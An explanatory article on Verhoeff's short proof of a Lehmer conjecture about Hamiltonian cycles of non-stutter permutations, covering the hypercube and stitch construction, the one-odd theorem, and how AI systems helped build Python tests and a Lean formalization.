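The signature (1,1,2), with one 0, one 1 and two 2s, shows how this works. Its 12 words form the four hypercubes 22|01, 12|02, 02|12 and 01|22, and three swaps link them:

- 2210 and 2120 link 22|01 to 12|02;
- 2201 and 2021 link 22|01 to 02|12;
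- 1022 and 1202 link 01|22 to 12|02.

The six words are all different, as the lemma requires.

The lemma's proof uses induction on the number of dominoes. A signature with one domino has only one hypercube, so it needs no swaps. Longer words fall into classes according to what their last domino holds. Within a class, removing the last domino leaves the words of a signature with two fewer objects, for which the induction already provides a set of swaps. Putting the last domino back turns each of these swaps into a swap between longer words, and the new swaps link all the hypercubes of the class.

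It remains to link the classes to one another. A swap across the last boundary changes what the last domino holds, so it can serve as a bridge. Let 0 and 1 be the two smallest colors. Verhoeff connects the classes to the class 01 as follows:

- a class whose last domino holds 0 or 1 and a larger color has a bridge to the class 01;
- a class with two different larger colors has a bridge to the class that holds 0 and the larger of the two;
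- the double 00 has a bridge to 01, and any other double, such as 22, has a bridge to the class that holds 0 and its own color, here 02.

Every class other than 01 therefore has one bridge that leads toward 01, directly or through one other class. The bridges create no loops, so the bridges and the copied swaps together form a tree.

### Why the induction needs free words

A bridge might use a word that is already on one of the copied swaps. Reversing a domino usually avoids this. If a bridge uses a word that ends in 02, the nearby copies can end in 20 instead. This choice can be made separately for each color that can stand just before the last domino, because the copied swaps never move that color.

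This remedy is not available in the double classes, since 22 is the same in both orders. A bridge that uses the word t22 can avoid a clash only if t itself is *free*, meaning that t is on none of the swaps chosen for the shorter signature.

The class 01 has a different problem, because for each larger color d it receives two bridges, one from the class that holds 0 and d and one from the class that holds 1 and d. Verhoeff places their ends at the words t10 and t01, with the same t in both. This uses both orders of the last domino, so t again has to be free. In the example, the free word 10 comes before the double in 1022, and the free word 22 comes before the last domino in both 2210 and 2201.

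A bridge also restricts which color t can end in. The two bridges for the color d need a t that ends in d, because the swap moves that d into the last domino. For a double, t must end in a different color, or the swap would change nothing. The induction therefore needs a free word ending in each color, not just one free word.

So Verhoeff proves a stronger lemma than constructing the cycle requires. One can always choose the set of swaps so that every color has such a free word, and the induction carries this property from shorter words to longer ones. For a color that occurs at least three times, such as 2, take a free word t of the shorter signature that ends in 2. Then t22 is free in the longer signature. No copied swap uses it because t is free, and the bridge of this class uses a word with a different color before the double. Five more cases cover the remaining possibilities. In the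 signature (1,1,2), for example, the words 1220, 0221 and 2102 are free and end in 0, 1 and 2.

Mütze observes that this kind of theorem is often easier to prove in a stronger form, because an induction can then assume more about the smaller cases. The free words and the extra edge in the hypercube cycles are good examples.

Verhoeff considers the free words new, along with the way the proof keeps the stitches apart. It chooses swaps between shorter words so that no two swaps share a word.

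### Rung, descent and root stitches

The lemma joins hypercubes whose words end in the same way. To use it for all non-stutters, the proof groups them by their endings. The row of doubles to the right of a word's rightmost mixed domino is its *trail*, which may be empty. Words belong to the same *family* if they have the same trail and their rightmost mixed dominoes hold the same two colors. In the signature (4,2), the squares A and B form one family, with an empty trail. The square C, whose words have the trail 00, is a family by itself.

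*Rung stitches*, such as the one between A and B, join the hypercubes within a family. They come from applying Lemma 18 to the part of the word before the rightmost mixed domino. Without that domino, its two colors have odd counts, so the lemma has to cover every signature of even length, though the theorem covers only all-even ones. No two swaps in the lemma share a word, so the rung stitches never use the same rung twice.

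A *descent stitch* connects a family with a trail to one with a shorter trail. Its swap exchanges a color of the rightmost mixed domino with the first color of the double that follows. This breaks up the double, so the rightmost mixed domino is one place further right and the trail is one double shorter. For example, in (4,2), the swap from 010100 to 010010 connects C to B.

A descent stitch also needs a mixed domino to flip. Verhoeff starts from a word in which the domino just before the rightmost mixed one holds the same two colors, and flips that earlier domino. Such a word always exists, because removing the rightmost mixed domino and the trail leaves an odd number of each of these colors. The flipped domino isn't the rightmost mixed one in either hypercube, so the stitch removes no rungs.

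Descents eventually lead to a family with no trail, whose words end in a mixed domino. There is one such family for each pair of colors, and the one for 0 and 1 is the root of the tree. Every other family without a trail has a *root stitch*, which leads to the root either directly or through one other family. For example, the swap from 021120 to 021210 changes the colors in the last domino from 0 and 2 to 0 and 1. A root stitch flips the first domino of the word, so it does not remove rungs either.

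Each family except the root now has exactly one stitch that leads toward the root, and the rung stitches connect the hypercubes inside each family, so the stitches together form a spanning tree of the hypercubes. *A book proof of the middle levels theorem* (2023) also finishes by showing that every cycle can be merged, step by step, with one central cycle.

No two of these stitches remove the same edge. Rung stitches use different rungs, and descent and root stitches use no rungs at all. It is also true that no hypercube has more than one descent or root stitch, which Verhoeff proves by comparing the rightmost mixed domino with the domino before it:

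- where a descent stitch starts, both hold the same two colors;
- where a root stitch starts, the earlier domino is a double of a third color;
- where either kind of stitch arrives, the two dominoes have exactly one color in common.

A starting hypercube therefore cannot also be an arriving one. The two dominoes and the trail then determine the stitch, provided that a descent stitch moves the larger color whenever either color could move.

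So each hypercube loses some of its rungs and at most one other edge, and a back-and-forth cycle can contain all of these edges. Merging the cycles along the tree gives the theorem's Hamiltonian cycle. The argument has no exceptional small cases.

### The dancers' signature

In the signature (2,2,2), a skeleton with one double has two mixed dominoes, each containing the other two colors. The double can have any of three colors and be in any of three places, so there are 9 squares. A skeleton without a double consists of the dominoes 01, 02 and 12 in some order, which gives 6 cubes. Together, the squares and cubes contain all 9 × 4 + 6 × 8 = 84 non-stutters.

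A tree on 15 hypercubes needs 14 stitches. For each pair of colors, the family of words that end in a mixed domino with those colors contains two squares and two cubes, and three rung stitches join them. The three swaps given above for (1,1,2) supply the rung stitches for the family that ends in 0 and 1. The three families have 9 rung stitches in all. Each of the other three squares ends in a double and is a family by itself, with one descent stitch. Two root stitches complete the tree.

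The table shows the descent and root stitches, each with one of its two swaps across a boundary. All five flip the first domino.

| Stitch | Swap across a boundary | Hypercube where it starts | Hypercube where it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| descent | 010122 → 010212 | 01, 01, 22 | 01, 02, 12 |
| descent | 020211 → 020121 | 02, 02, 11 | 02, 01, 12 |
| descent | 121200 → 121020 | 12, 12, 00 | 12, 01, 02 |
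| root | 021120 → 021210 | 02, 11, 02 | 02, 12, 01 |
| root | 120021 → 120201 | 12, 00, 12 | 12, 02, 01 |

The ten hypercubes in the last two columns are all different, as they should be.

This signature also shows why the descent stitches need the rule about the larger color. The stitch from 02|02|11 could move either the 0 or the 2, and under the rule it moves the 2. If it moved the 0, it would go from 022011 to 022101 and arrive in the cube 02|12|01, where a root stitch already arrives. That cube would then have to lose two edges that are not rungs, one between 021210 and 201210 and one between 022101 and 202101.

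No cycle that uses all four rungs of the cube contains both of these edges. They lie on opposite sides of the square formed by the first two dominoes. In a back-and-forth cycle, the last domino is in the same order on opposite sides of that square, but it is 10 on one of these edges and 01 on the other. With the rule, only the edge between 021210 and 201210 has to be removed from the cube, and that edge is on the cycle shown earlier.

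Merging all 15 cycles gives a single cycle of 84 words. Each of the 14 stitches adds two swaps that cross from one hypercube to another, so 28 of the cycle's 84 steps are crossings and the other 56 flip a domino.

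## How does the proof cover colors that occur an odd number of times?

The proof splits signatures by how many colors have an odd count. If none do, the construction with hypercubes and stitches gives a Hamiltonian cycle. If two or more do, no word is a stutter, and Stachowiak's 1992 theorem gives a cycle through all the words, except in the families that have only a path. The remaining signatures have at least three colors and exactly one odd count, like (4,2,3). A second new theorem in Verhoeff's paper, the one-odd theorem, states that the non-stutters of these signatures also have a Hamiltonian cycle.

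When some colors occur an odd number of times, the proof starts by dividing the words differently than in the all-even case, because a word can now have only one mixed domino. For example, 000211220 in (4,2,3) splits into 00|02|11|22 with a 0 left over. Its hypercube is a single edge, so the all-even method has no cycle to merge with the others.

### Sorting the words by last color

The signature (4,2,3) has four 0s, two 1s and three 2s, which make 1,260 words. Each word has nine positions, so its last color belongs to no domino. In a stutter, this leftover color must be the one with an odd count, so all 12 stutters end in 2. The other 1,248 words fall into three *last-color blocks*:

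| Last color | Signature without it | Non-stutters | Source of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4,2,2) | 408 | all-even theorem |
| 0 | (3,2,3) | 560 | Stachowiak's theorem |
| 1 | (4,1,3) | 280 | Stachowiak's theorem |

Removing a final 2 makes every color's count even. Removing a final 0 or 1 makes that color's count odd and leaves the count of 2 odd.

In every signature with one odd count, the last-color block of the odd color has only even counts, and each of the other blocks has exactly two odd counts. Stachowiak's theorem provides a cycle for each of the latter, unless removing the last color leaves a signature of the form (2k,1,1). That happens only if the full signature is (2j,2,1) or a reordering of it, and the proof handles this family separately.

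The remaining task is to merge the cycles of the blocks. Swaps among the first eight positions of a nine-letter word don't change its last color, so every connection between blocks swaps the last two positions.

### Why the cycles are hard to join

Alternating a swap near the start of a word with a swap of its last two positions gives a loop of four words, much like a stitch:

011002220 → 101002220 → 101002202 → 011002202 → back to 011002220.

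The first step stays among words ending in 0, and the third stays among words ending in 2. If both steps are edges of their blocks' cycles, the loop merges the two cycles.

The proof builds the all-even cycle itself, so it can influence which edges that cycle contains. But for the block ending in 0, Stachowiak's theorem guarantees only that a cycle exists, and that cycle might not contain the edge between 011002220 and 101002220.

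One option would be to work out which edges Stachowiak's construction uses. This would take a lot of work, judging by Opperman's program for the construction, *Source code for core.stachowiak*. For just one of the lemmas, the program splits a graph into parts, splits those into three kinds of pieces, finds a cycle in each piece and connects the pieces at specified words. A proof that relied on particular edges would have to follow them through all of these steps.

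The short proof instead works with any Hamiltonian cycle in its block. It picks a word with so few available edges that the cycle must use at least one suitable edge there. It chooses the all-even cycle only afterward, so that this second cycle contains the matching edge.

### Shifted stutters

The word 01100220 has the doubles 11, 00 and 22 in the middle and a single 0 at each end. It looks like a stutter whose doubles have moved one place to the right, and Verhoeff calls it a *shifted stutter*. The color at the two ends of a shifted stutter must differ from the last double's color.

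The word splits into the dominoes 01|10|02|20. The colors on either side of each boundary are the same, so no swap across a boundary is possible. Every possible swap therefore flips a domino and leads to a word in the same hypercube.

Adding a final 2 gives 011002202, which is in the all-even block. Swapping its last two positions gives 011002220, which is in the block ending in 0, and the proof joins the two blocks at this swap.

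A Hamiltonian cycle of the block ending in 0 must use two edges at the word 011002220. Each edge swaps two neighboring positions with different colors. The final 0 is fixed within the block, so the only possible swaps are in the first eight positions, 01100222, and they flip the first, second or third domino. Each of these three edges has a parallel edge in the all-even block, which flips the same domino of 01100220. The proof can therefore join the blocks there whichever two edges the cycle uses.

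Most words would not work. In the same block, 021201020 has seven neighbors, three of which are reached by swaps across a boundary between dominoes. A cycle could use two of those three swaps. Their partner edges, where they exist, would run between different hypercubes, and the proof has no general way to make the all-even cycle contain such an edge.

For the block ending in 1, the shifted stutter is 10022001, and the corresponding word in the block is 100220021. This word has four neighbors in its block. Three come from flipping one of the first three dominoes, and the fourth comes from swapping the 0 and the 2 just before the final 1. That swap has no partner, because it moves the 2 that has to change places with the final 1. Verhoeff calls this edge the *exit*. The cycle uses two edges at the word, and only one can be the exit, so it must use at least one edge with a partner.

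### Rerouting the all-even cycle

Suppose Stachowiak's cycle uses the edge between 011002220 and 101002220. Removing the last 2 from each word gives its partner, the edge between 01100220 and 10100220. This partner edge belongs to a hypercube of 16 words with the skeleton 01|01|02|02. The all-even cycle has to contain this partner edge.

In the all-even construction, the cycle through a hypercube can contain all the rungs (the edges that flip the rightmost mixed domino) and any one other edge. The partner flips one of the first three dominoes, and the fourth is also mixed, so the partner is not a rung. It could therefore be the one other edge, as long as we don't already need that choice for something else.

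Only descent and root stitches remove edges other than rungs. Verhoeff builds them from words in which nearly all dominoes are doubles, and no hypercube they touch has more than three mixed dominoes. The hypercube of 01100220 has four, so these stitches never touch it. Only rung stitches touch it, and they cannot remove the partner.

The proof can therefore replace the cycle inside this hypercube with one that contains all the rungs and the partner. All the stitches still work, and every other hypercube keeps its cycle. Merging the cycles then gives a single cycle that contains the required edge and passes through all 408 words of the all-even block.

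The block ending in 1 needs its own partner, which must be in a different hypercube because each hypercube has only one free choice. This is always true when the shifted stutters use at least three colors. In a shifted stutter, the right-hand color of each domino is also the left-hand color of the next, so the skeleton and the first color determine the whole word.

For the skeleton 01|01|02|02, starting with 0 gives the shifted stutter 01|10|02|20. Starting with 1 gives 10|01, but the third domino would then have to start with 1, and it contains only 0 and 2. Two shifted stutters can fit the same skeleton only if every domino contains the same two colors, as in 01100110 and 10011001.

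With both partners in place, the three cycles of (4,2,3) merge into one. The walk passes through all 560 words that end in 0, then some of those that end in 2, then all 280 that end in 1, and finally the rest of those that end in 2. In the cycle that Verhoeff drew as an ornament for a decorated edition of his paper, these four stretches take 560, 236, 280 and 172 steps, counting the step into the next block. The 12 stutters add two steps each, for a total of 1,272.

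### Finding enough color changes

The dimension of a shifted stutter's hypercube depends on the order of its colors. Around a circle, the colors of 01100220 go from 0 to 1, to 0, to 2 and back to 0, which is four changes. Each change produces a mixed domino, so the dimension is four. The word 10022001 also has four changes, from 1 to 0, to 2, to 0 and back to 1.

Not every signature has a shifted stutter with four changes. The table lists the cases by what remains after removing one object of the odd color.

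| What remains | Color changes | How the proof gets the partner edge |
|---|---|---|
| four or more colors | at least four | reroutes the cycle in the hypercube |
| three colors, but not (2,2,2) | four | reroutes the cycle in the hypercube |
| (2,2,2) | three | uses an explicit cycle of 84 words |
| two colors, each at least four times | two | finds it in a square, whose cycle has all four edges |
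| two colors, one of them twice | | uses the separate construction for (2j,2,1) |

With four or more colors, any shifted stutter works, because it contains every color and so changes color at least four times. With three colors, the order matters. If the color at the ends occurs at least four times, some of its doubles can go between the other two colors, as in 01100220. If the end color occurs only twice, another color must occur at least four times, and splitting that color into two groups gives a word like 10022001.

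The signature (4,4,1) is an example of the two-color case. For the block ending in 0, the shifted stutter is 00011110, and the corresponding word is 000111120. That word has only two neighbors in its block, 001011120 and 000111210, so every Hamiltonian cycle of the block uses both edges. The edge to 000111210 is the exit, so the edge to 001011120 must supply the connection.

Its partner is the edge between 00011110 and 00101110. This edge belongs to a square, so the square's cycle contains it from the start. No stitch can remove an edge at a shifted stutter, because every word in a stitch has two different colors at the boundary where the swap takes place, and a shifted stutter has no such boundary. The partner therefore stays on the cycle.

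### The explicit cycle of 84 words

The exception (2,2,2) arises when the full signature is (3,2,2) or (2,2,2,1). The all-even theorem already gives a cycle for the dancers' signature, but that cycle may lack the edges needed to attach the other blocks.

The signature (2,2,2) has six shifted stutters, one in each of its six cubes. In the tree of stitches described earlier, five of these cubes lose an edge to a descent or root stitch. The cycle in each of those five must contain that edge and all the rungs, so the proof cannot also choose an edge at the shifted stutter.

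Verhoeff therefore lists a different cycle of 84 words. At each of the shifted stutters 011220, 122001 and 200112, this cycle contains both the edge that flips the first domino and the edge that flips the second. For instance, it goes from 012120 to 011220 and then to 101220. So whichever suitable edge a Stachowiak cycle uses, Verhoeff's cycle contains its partner.

A symmetry makes this cycle easier to check. The cycle consists of a path of 28 words, from 001212 to 121020, followed by two copies with the colors renamed. Changing 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0 in each path gives the next. The first path's last word, 121020, is one swap away from 112020, where the first copy begins. A reader has to check only the 28 words of the first path, and that the renaming never turns one of them into another.

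### The family (2j,2,1)

In the signature (2j,2,1), the words ending in 1 form a last-color block with the signature (2j,1,1). This block has no Hamiltonian cycle because it has one crossing too few between the words with the 1 before the 2 and those with the 2 before the 1.

The proof at first leaves out the two words at the ends of a crossing, so 2j crossings remain. This also removes an even word from the half with the 1 first, which reduces that half's surplus of even words by one and the number of crossings a cycle needs by two. A cycle through the remaining words therefore needs exactly 2j crossings. The count no longer rules out such a cycle, but the cycle has to use every remaining crossing.

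To construct one, Verhoeff places the words on a grid according to the positions of the 1 and the 2. Swapping either of them with a 0 is a step along a row or column. The diagonal is empty because the 1 and the 2 cannot be in the same position. Swapping the 1 and the 2 when they are adjacent crosses the diagonal.

For (4,1,1), he leaves out 000210 and 000120. The other 28 words have the following cycle:

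1. Start at 210000. The 1 moves to the far right, the 2 moves one place to the right, and the 1 comes back to meet it at 021000.
2. Swapping the two gives 012000. The 2 moves right as far as 010020, the 1 moves one place to the right, and the 2 comes back to meet it at 001200.
3. Swapping them gives 002100. The 1 moves to the far right, and the 2 follows until the word is 000021.
4. Swapping them gives 000012. The 1 moves to the far left, and the 2 follows until the word is 120000. One more swap returns to 210000.

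Each of the four remaining crossings occurs once. For larger j, the cycle makes more turns of the same kind.

Stachowiak's work contains a similar device. According to *Source code for core.stachowiak*, his second lemma builds a cycle for two single objects and a run of identical ones. When the run has even length, the cycle leaves out two words in which the single objects are next to each other at one end. Verhoeff leaves out a different pair, which is more useful because it is next to an edge that every cycle of the neighboring block must use.

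In the full signature (4,2,1), the two missing words are 0002101 and 0001201. Next to them, in the block ending in 0, are 0002110 and 0001210. Within that block, 0002110 has only two neighbors, so every Hamiltonian cycle goes directly between 0002110 and 0001210 at some point. Replacing this step with

0002110 → 0002101 → 0001201 → 0001210

brings the missing words into the cycle.

Two more words in the same block, 0001120 and 2000110, have only two neighbors each. An edge at 0001120 has a partner that every cycle of the block ending in 2 must use. An edge at 2000110 has a partner on the first leg of the 28-word cycle above. These edges join the remaining cycles into one cycle through all 60 + 12 + 28 + 2 = 102 non-stutters. The argument works for every j of at least two, with more 0s in the same places.

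Verhoeff's 2017 sketch for this family connected paths with specified endpoints but did not spell out the last join.

The smallest member of the family, (2,2,1), needs different treatment because it has two blocks without a cycle. Removing a final 0 leaves (1,2,1) and removing a final 1 leaves (2,1,1), which are the same signature in a different order. Verhoeff lists a cycle through the 28 non-stutters of (2,2,1). This is the second and last list of words that the proof depends on, and both lists are short.

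### What the proof takes from Stachowiak

These cases complete the one-odd theorem. Together with the all-even theorem and Stachowiak's theorem, it proves Verhoeff's reformulated conjecture.

The one-odd theorem uses the all-even theorem for a shorter signature. This is not circular, because the proof of the all-even theorem does not use the one-odd theorem. Stachowiak's theorem was published long before either.

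The all-even theorem is self-contained, since the paper proves everything it needs. The main theorem isn't, because it relies on Stachowiak's theorem in three places:

- for all signatures with two or more odd counts, where it is the whole proof;
- for the last-color blocks in the general one-odd case;
- for the block ending in 0 in the family (2j,2,1).

The proof of under 30 pages relies on Stachowiak's 1992 result without reproving it. That result takes eight journal pages, and relying on published theorems is normal in mathematics. The short proof needs only the fact that these cycles exist, so a different proof of their existence could replace Stachowiak's without any change to the rest of the argument.

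The citation needs some care because Stachowiak's main theorem is about Hamiltonian paths, and the statement about cycles comes from two of his lemmas. Verhoeff reports checking the lemmas' conditions against the printed article. Stachowiak's article also cites the existence of a path for two colors with odd counts, which Eades, Hickey and Read proved in 1984.

Verhoeff writes that his 2017 result on two colors serves only to show that the list of exceptions is exact. This holds for the reformulated conjecture, but Lehmer's original conjecture also requires the Hamiltonian paths in the exceptional families.

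Verhoeff lists a self-contained proof for exactly two odd counts as future work. Such a proof would remove the need for Stachowiak's theorem in the one-odd case, but signatures with three or more odd counts would still depend on it. Unlike the written paper, the Lean version includes proofs of Stachowiak's theorem and of the two-color path that the theorem relies on.

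## How was the shorter proof checked?

Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Verhoeff's university, warns in *AI in math* (Vels, 2026) that an AI-generated proof can look flawless and still be completely wrong. Verhoeff's project checked the short proof by computer in two ways. Python programs carry out its constructions for small signatures, and a Lean version proves the theorem for all signatures.

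### Building the cycles by program

The Python package, nswap, follows the proof literally. Given a signature with only even counts, for example, it sorts the words into hypercubes, chooses stitches by the paper's rules, merges the cycles and returns a list of words. It never searches for a route. A search program can often find a Hamiltonian cycle in a small graph even if the proof's construction is wrong, so its success would not be evidence that the construction works.

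A separate test then rebuilds the non-stutter graph from its definition. It checks that the list contains every non-stutter exactly once, that each word is one swap away from the next, and that the last word is one swap away from the first.

The main run did this for 210 signatures, with 531,918 words in all, and took 4.1 seconds. The all-even construction built 66 of the cycles, the one-odd construction 40, and Stachowiak's construction the other 104. The largest graph, for the signature (4,2,2,2), has 18,840 words, which are the signature's 18,900 words minus 60 stutters. The package also correctly rejected 81 signatures from the two exceptional families.

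A correct cycle at the end could still hide a false claim in the middle of the proof, so other tests check the intermediate steps:

- For 682 signatures of even length, up to ten objects, the swaps that link the hypercubes share no word, form a spanning tree and leave a free word for every color.
- For 778 signatures of up to 16 objects, exactly one case of the proof applies, or the signature is one of the exceptions.
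- The special construction for (2j,2,1) works up to j = 6, which means 15 objects.
- Stachowiak's construction gives correct cycles for 289 signatures, with 1,575,778 words in all.

For (2,1,1) and (4,1,1), an exhaustive search also confirmed that no cycle exists.

Tests like these are good at catching a missing condition. For example, without the larger-color rule for descent stitches, the dancers' signature could fail the test that allows only one descent or root stitch per hypercube. The main run also includes (2,2,1,1,1), one of the two signatures on which Opperman's program failed. It excludes the other, (3,3,3,2), which has 92,400 words, because the run stops at 20,000.

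That limit is low enough to exclude even (4,4,4), four dancers in each of three colors, which has too many words for the run. When one color has an odd count, the proof relies mostly on rerouting the all-even cycle, a method that first applies at nine objects. Signatures of this kind always have odd length, and the run goes no further than 12 objects when there are three or more colors, so it tests the rerouting only at lengths nine and eleven. It would miss a mistake that first appears at length 13. Faster computers could raise the limit, but the conjecture covers infinitely many signatures.

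A smaller worry is that the same AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced both the constructions and the tests, so one misunderstanding could have affected both. But the final test is simple enough that a skeptical reader could write their own version in a few dozen lines of Python.

### The Lean version

Lean can handle all signatures because it checks the reasoning, not individual examples. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms. The project used Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean.

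Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, wrote formal versions of the hypercube proof and of Stachowiak's 1992 paper. These are separate packages, and each assumes one result without proving it. A third part, the bridges, proves what is missing and joins the two packages into one theorem.

| Part | Lines of Lean, about | What it proves | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube package | 10,800 | the all-even and one-odd theorems | cycles for signatures with exactly two odd counts |
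| Stachowiak package | 8,300 | the results of Stachowiak's paper | a path for two colors that both have odd counts |
| Bridges and preliminaries | 18,700 | the missing path, and the links between the packages | nothing |

The bridges first prove that the two-color path exists, which completes Stachowiak's theorem. That theorem then supplies the cycles that the hypercube package needs for the one-odd case. The bridges also have to show that the packages are about the same objects. If two packages define a word or a swap differently, a theorem from one can't be used in the other without a proof that the definitions match.

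Verhoeff puts the total at about 37,700 lines, while IO+ gives around 35,000. The third part is so long because it also includes basic facts about stutters, Verhoeff's 2017 reduction and some of the project's own library.

Lean lets an author write the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof. The file still compiles, with a warning, so compiling doesn't show that a proof is complete. Verhoeff reports that his Lean version contains no "sorry". He also used a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. A "sorry" in any of those proofs would appear in the list as an extra axiom.

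For the main theorem, the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, on which much of Mathlib also relies:

- *Propositional extensionality*: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- *Choice*: one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty.
- *Quotient soundness*: when one groups objects into classes, related objects belong to the same class.

It is important to check the main theorem itself in this way, not only the lemmas around it. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) describes Aristotle's attempt at a problem from the 2009 International Mathematical Olympiad. The resulting file contained four verified helper lemmas, and the paper stresses that such a file's value as evidence depends on which statements Lean has verified.

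### What a reader still has to confirm

A Harmonic employee who posts on the forum Hacker News as maxwells-daemon wrote in January 2026 that a Lean proof leaves no doubt, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly". A person has to check that condition, because Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions mean what a mathematician thinks they mean.

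For example, suppose the formal definition of a swap let any two objects trade places, not just neighbors. The graph would have many more links, a Hamiltonian cycle would be easier to find, and Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The same could happen if the list of exceptions were too long, because the theorem would cover fewer signatures than the conjecture.

The reader has to inspect only the final statement and the definitions it uses (signature, word, swap, stutter, Hamiltonian cycle and the two exceptional families), which take up far fewer than 37,700 lines. An odd definition inside the hypercube package doesn't matter, because the bridges prove that the result carries over to the paper's own definitions.

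The final statement is Verhoeff's reformulated conjecture. Proving Lehmer's original conjecture also requires the 2017 reduction and the paths in the exceptional families. The Lean version includes the reduction and the paths for two colors. For the signatures (2k,1,1), Verhoeff mentions in his paper a formal proof that no cycle exists, but not one for the path. He constructed that path in 2017, so its existence is not in doubt, but a reader who wants Lehmer's own statement may have to combine these results.

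Lean also doesn't check the English text. The written proof could contain a slip that isn't in the formal version, and the theorem would still be true. To help readers compare the two, each package comes with a "blueprint", a guide that links every mathematical statement to its counterpart in Lean. The blueprint for the hypercube package follows the order of the paper.

### Aristotle, DeepSeek and Spike-1

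Harmonic, founded in 2023 and based in Palo Alto, California, describes its goal as a "mathematical superintelligence" that guarantees accuracy. Aristotle relies on Lean for that guarantee. Part of the system takes a Lean proof with gaps and tries to fill them, using a large AI model to guide a search through many possible steps at once. Aristotle can also use informal reasoning, but Harmonic counts a problem as solved only when Lean has checked a complete proof.

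An ordinary written proof can also guide Aristotle. According to maxwells-daemon, Aristotle has a good chance of translating such a proof into Lean if the proof is correct. This suits Verhoeff's project, which was to formalize an existing written argument.

Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports gold-medal-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and says a beta version solved, with formal proofs, several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system also scored 96.8% on a benchmark for verifying computer code.

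Anyone has been able to sign up for Aristotle since January 2026. Sharpe (2026), an early user, wrote in *Aristotle's waitlist is gone* that it filled gaps in simple Lean proofs faster than he could, but that the results "aren't very nice-looking" and could be shorter. Ugly code doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof, but it makes the proof harder for people to learn from and maintain.

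DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did the work around Aristotle's packages. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) released the model on September 10, less than two weeks before Opus 5.5. It has 552 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 8 billion of them at a time to read text and 16 billion to write it. DeepSeek offers the model for download under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, so a university can run it on its own machines.

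According to the press account in IO+, DeepSeek turned the steps of the proof into a program and checked them on concrete examples, and Aristotle then wrote the formal verification. In his paper, Verhoeff also credits DeepSeek with the bridges between the Lean packages and with "the preparation of this article", but he doesn't say whether this means drafting, editing or just formatting the text.

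So Aristotle did not write the whole Lean version. The part that contains the bridges makes up about half of the lines, although Verhoeff does not say how much of its library code came from DeepSeek. Who wrote each part does not affect whether the proofs are valid, because Lean checks every line in the same way. But a careful reader should look at the bridges, because they connect Aristotle's work to the paper's definitions, which a person has to confirm.

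The project ran DeepSeek on the university's supercomputer, Spike-1. It consists of four Nvidia DGX B200 systems with 32 graphics processors in total, according to the TU/e Supercomputing Center's *Spike-1 GPU Cluster*. The machine is in Kajaani, Finland, according to the center's *SPIKE-1 open to general research* (2025), and the university newspaper Cursor's *TU/e to help companies in Brabant with AI supercomputer* also places it in a Finnish data center. *Spike-1 GPU Cluster*, however, describes it as hosted at the university.

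Spike-1 has run downloadable AI models for the university's researchers since at least early September 2026. The TU/e Supercomputing Center promises in *Spike-1 provides SOTA sovereign LLMs access to all TU/e researchers* (2026) that prompts never leave its machines and that it does not store them. The announcement does not list V4.1 Flash, which came out eight days later, but the center says it often adds new models on the day of their release.

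The finished Python checks use only the standard library and don't need a supercomputer. The longer official run for Stachowiak's construction took 274 seconds. Spike-1 was useful mainly because it could run a large AI model quickly.

### Can others repeat the checks?

Verhoeff distributes the Python package and the Lean version with his preprint. The Python package has about 5,400 lines, with another 3,800 for the tests, and runs on Python 3.11 or later. The Lean version is tied to one release of Lean and the matching release of Mathlib, so later changes to either cannot break it.

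Anyone who rebuilds the Lean version can confirm that it compiles and print the list of axioms it uses, without trusting Verhoeff or any of the AI systems. Verhoeff is updating the code to a current version of Lean and wants to offer the more stable parts to Mathlib. Mathlib's maintainers review new material before accepting it, so people outside the project would read those parts.

The press coverage offers little outside comment on the proof, and IO+ quotes only Verhoeff.

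A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a much more famous problem about prime numbers, got a very different reception. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, announced it on November 20, 2026. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the organization behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day. WATTBA's *Bewijs van Riemann-hypothese doorstaat onafhankelijke computercontrole* (2026) reports that dozens of people and several checking programs also confirmed it.

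That proof has roughly 17 million lines of code, about 450 times as many as the Lean version of Lehmer's conjecture, and Alpöge released it without a paper explaining it. Verhoeff's readers have a much easier task because they can both run the code and read the written argument.

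## How do the two proofs differ?

Both proofs cover the non-stutters with separate cycles and then merge the cycles into one. They differ mainly in the choice of cycles. The long proof has to merge large cycles whose edges are hard to control, while the short proof begins with hypercubes, where one can choose the cycle edge by edge.

The long proof is unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare the two texts. Verhoeff describes it in a few sentences of his 2026 paper and leaves its programs out of the material he distributes.

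### The long route

The project first tried to merge the loops of a cycle cover. The natural place to start was Verhoeff's 2017 cover, which groups the words of an all-even signature by their last domino. For the dancers' signature (2,2,2), the words that end in 00 form a loop of four words, as do those that end in 11 and those that end in 22. The words that end in 01 or 10 form a loop of 24 words, as do those that end in 02 or 20 and those that end in 12 or 21. Together the six loops contain all 84 non-stutters.

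There are 16 pairs of parallel edges between these six loops, but the proof needs suitable pairs for every signature. Even Opperman's software, which merges loops of this kind, has a "naive" gluing option for when the edge it tries to use is not on the loop.

The project's later approach splits the words by their last colors and fixes the edges used for merging before constructing the cycles. The two-color case, which Verhoeff settled in 2017, gives a small example. To find a path for (5,2), one separates the words that end in 1 from those that end in 0. The first group has a path that contains the edge between 0100001 and 1000001. Swapping the last two positions of these words gives 0100010 and 1000010 in the second group, so the path can merge with the second group's cycle there, but only if the cycle contains the edge between those two words.

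The proof therefore needs a cycle for (4,2) that contains the edge between 010001 and 100001, not just any cycle, and it has to guarantee a similar edge for every pair of even counts. Two guaranteed edges are enough for the whole induction when there are two colors. With more colors there are more groups to join, and the cycles for the smaller cases must contain every edge that the larger cases need.

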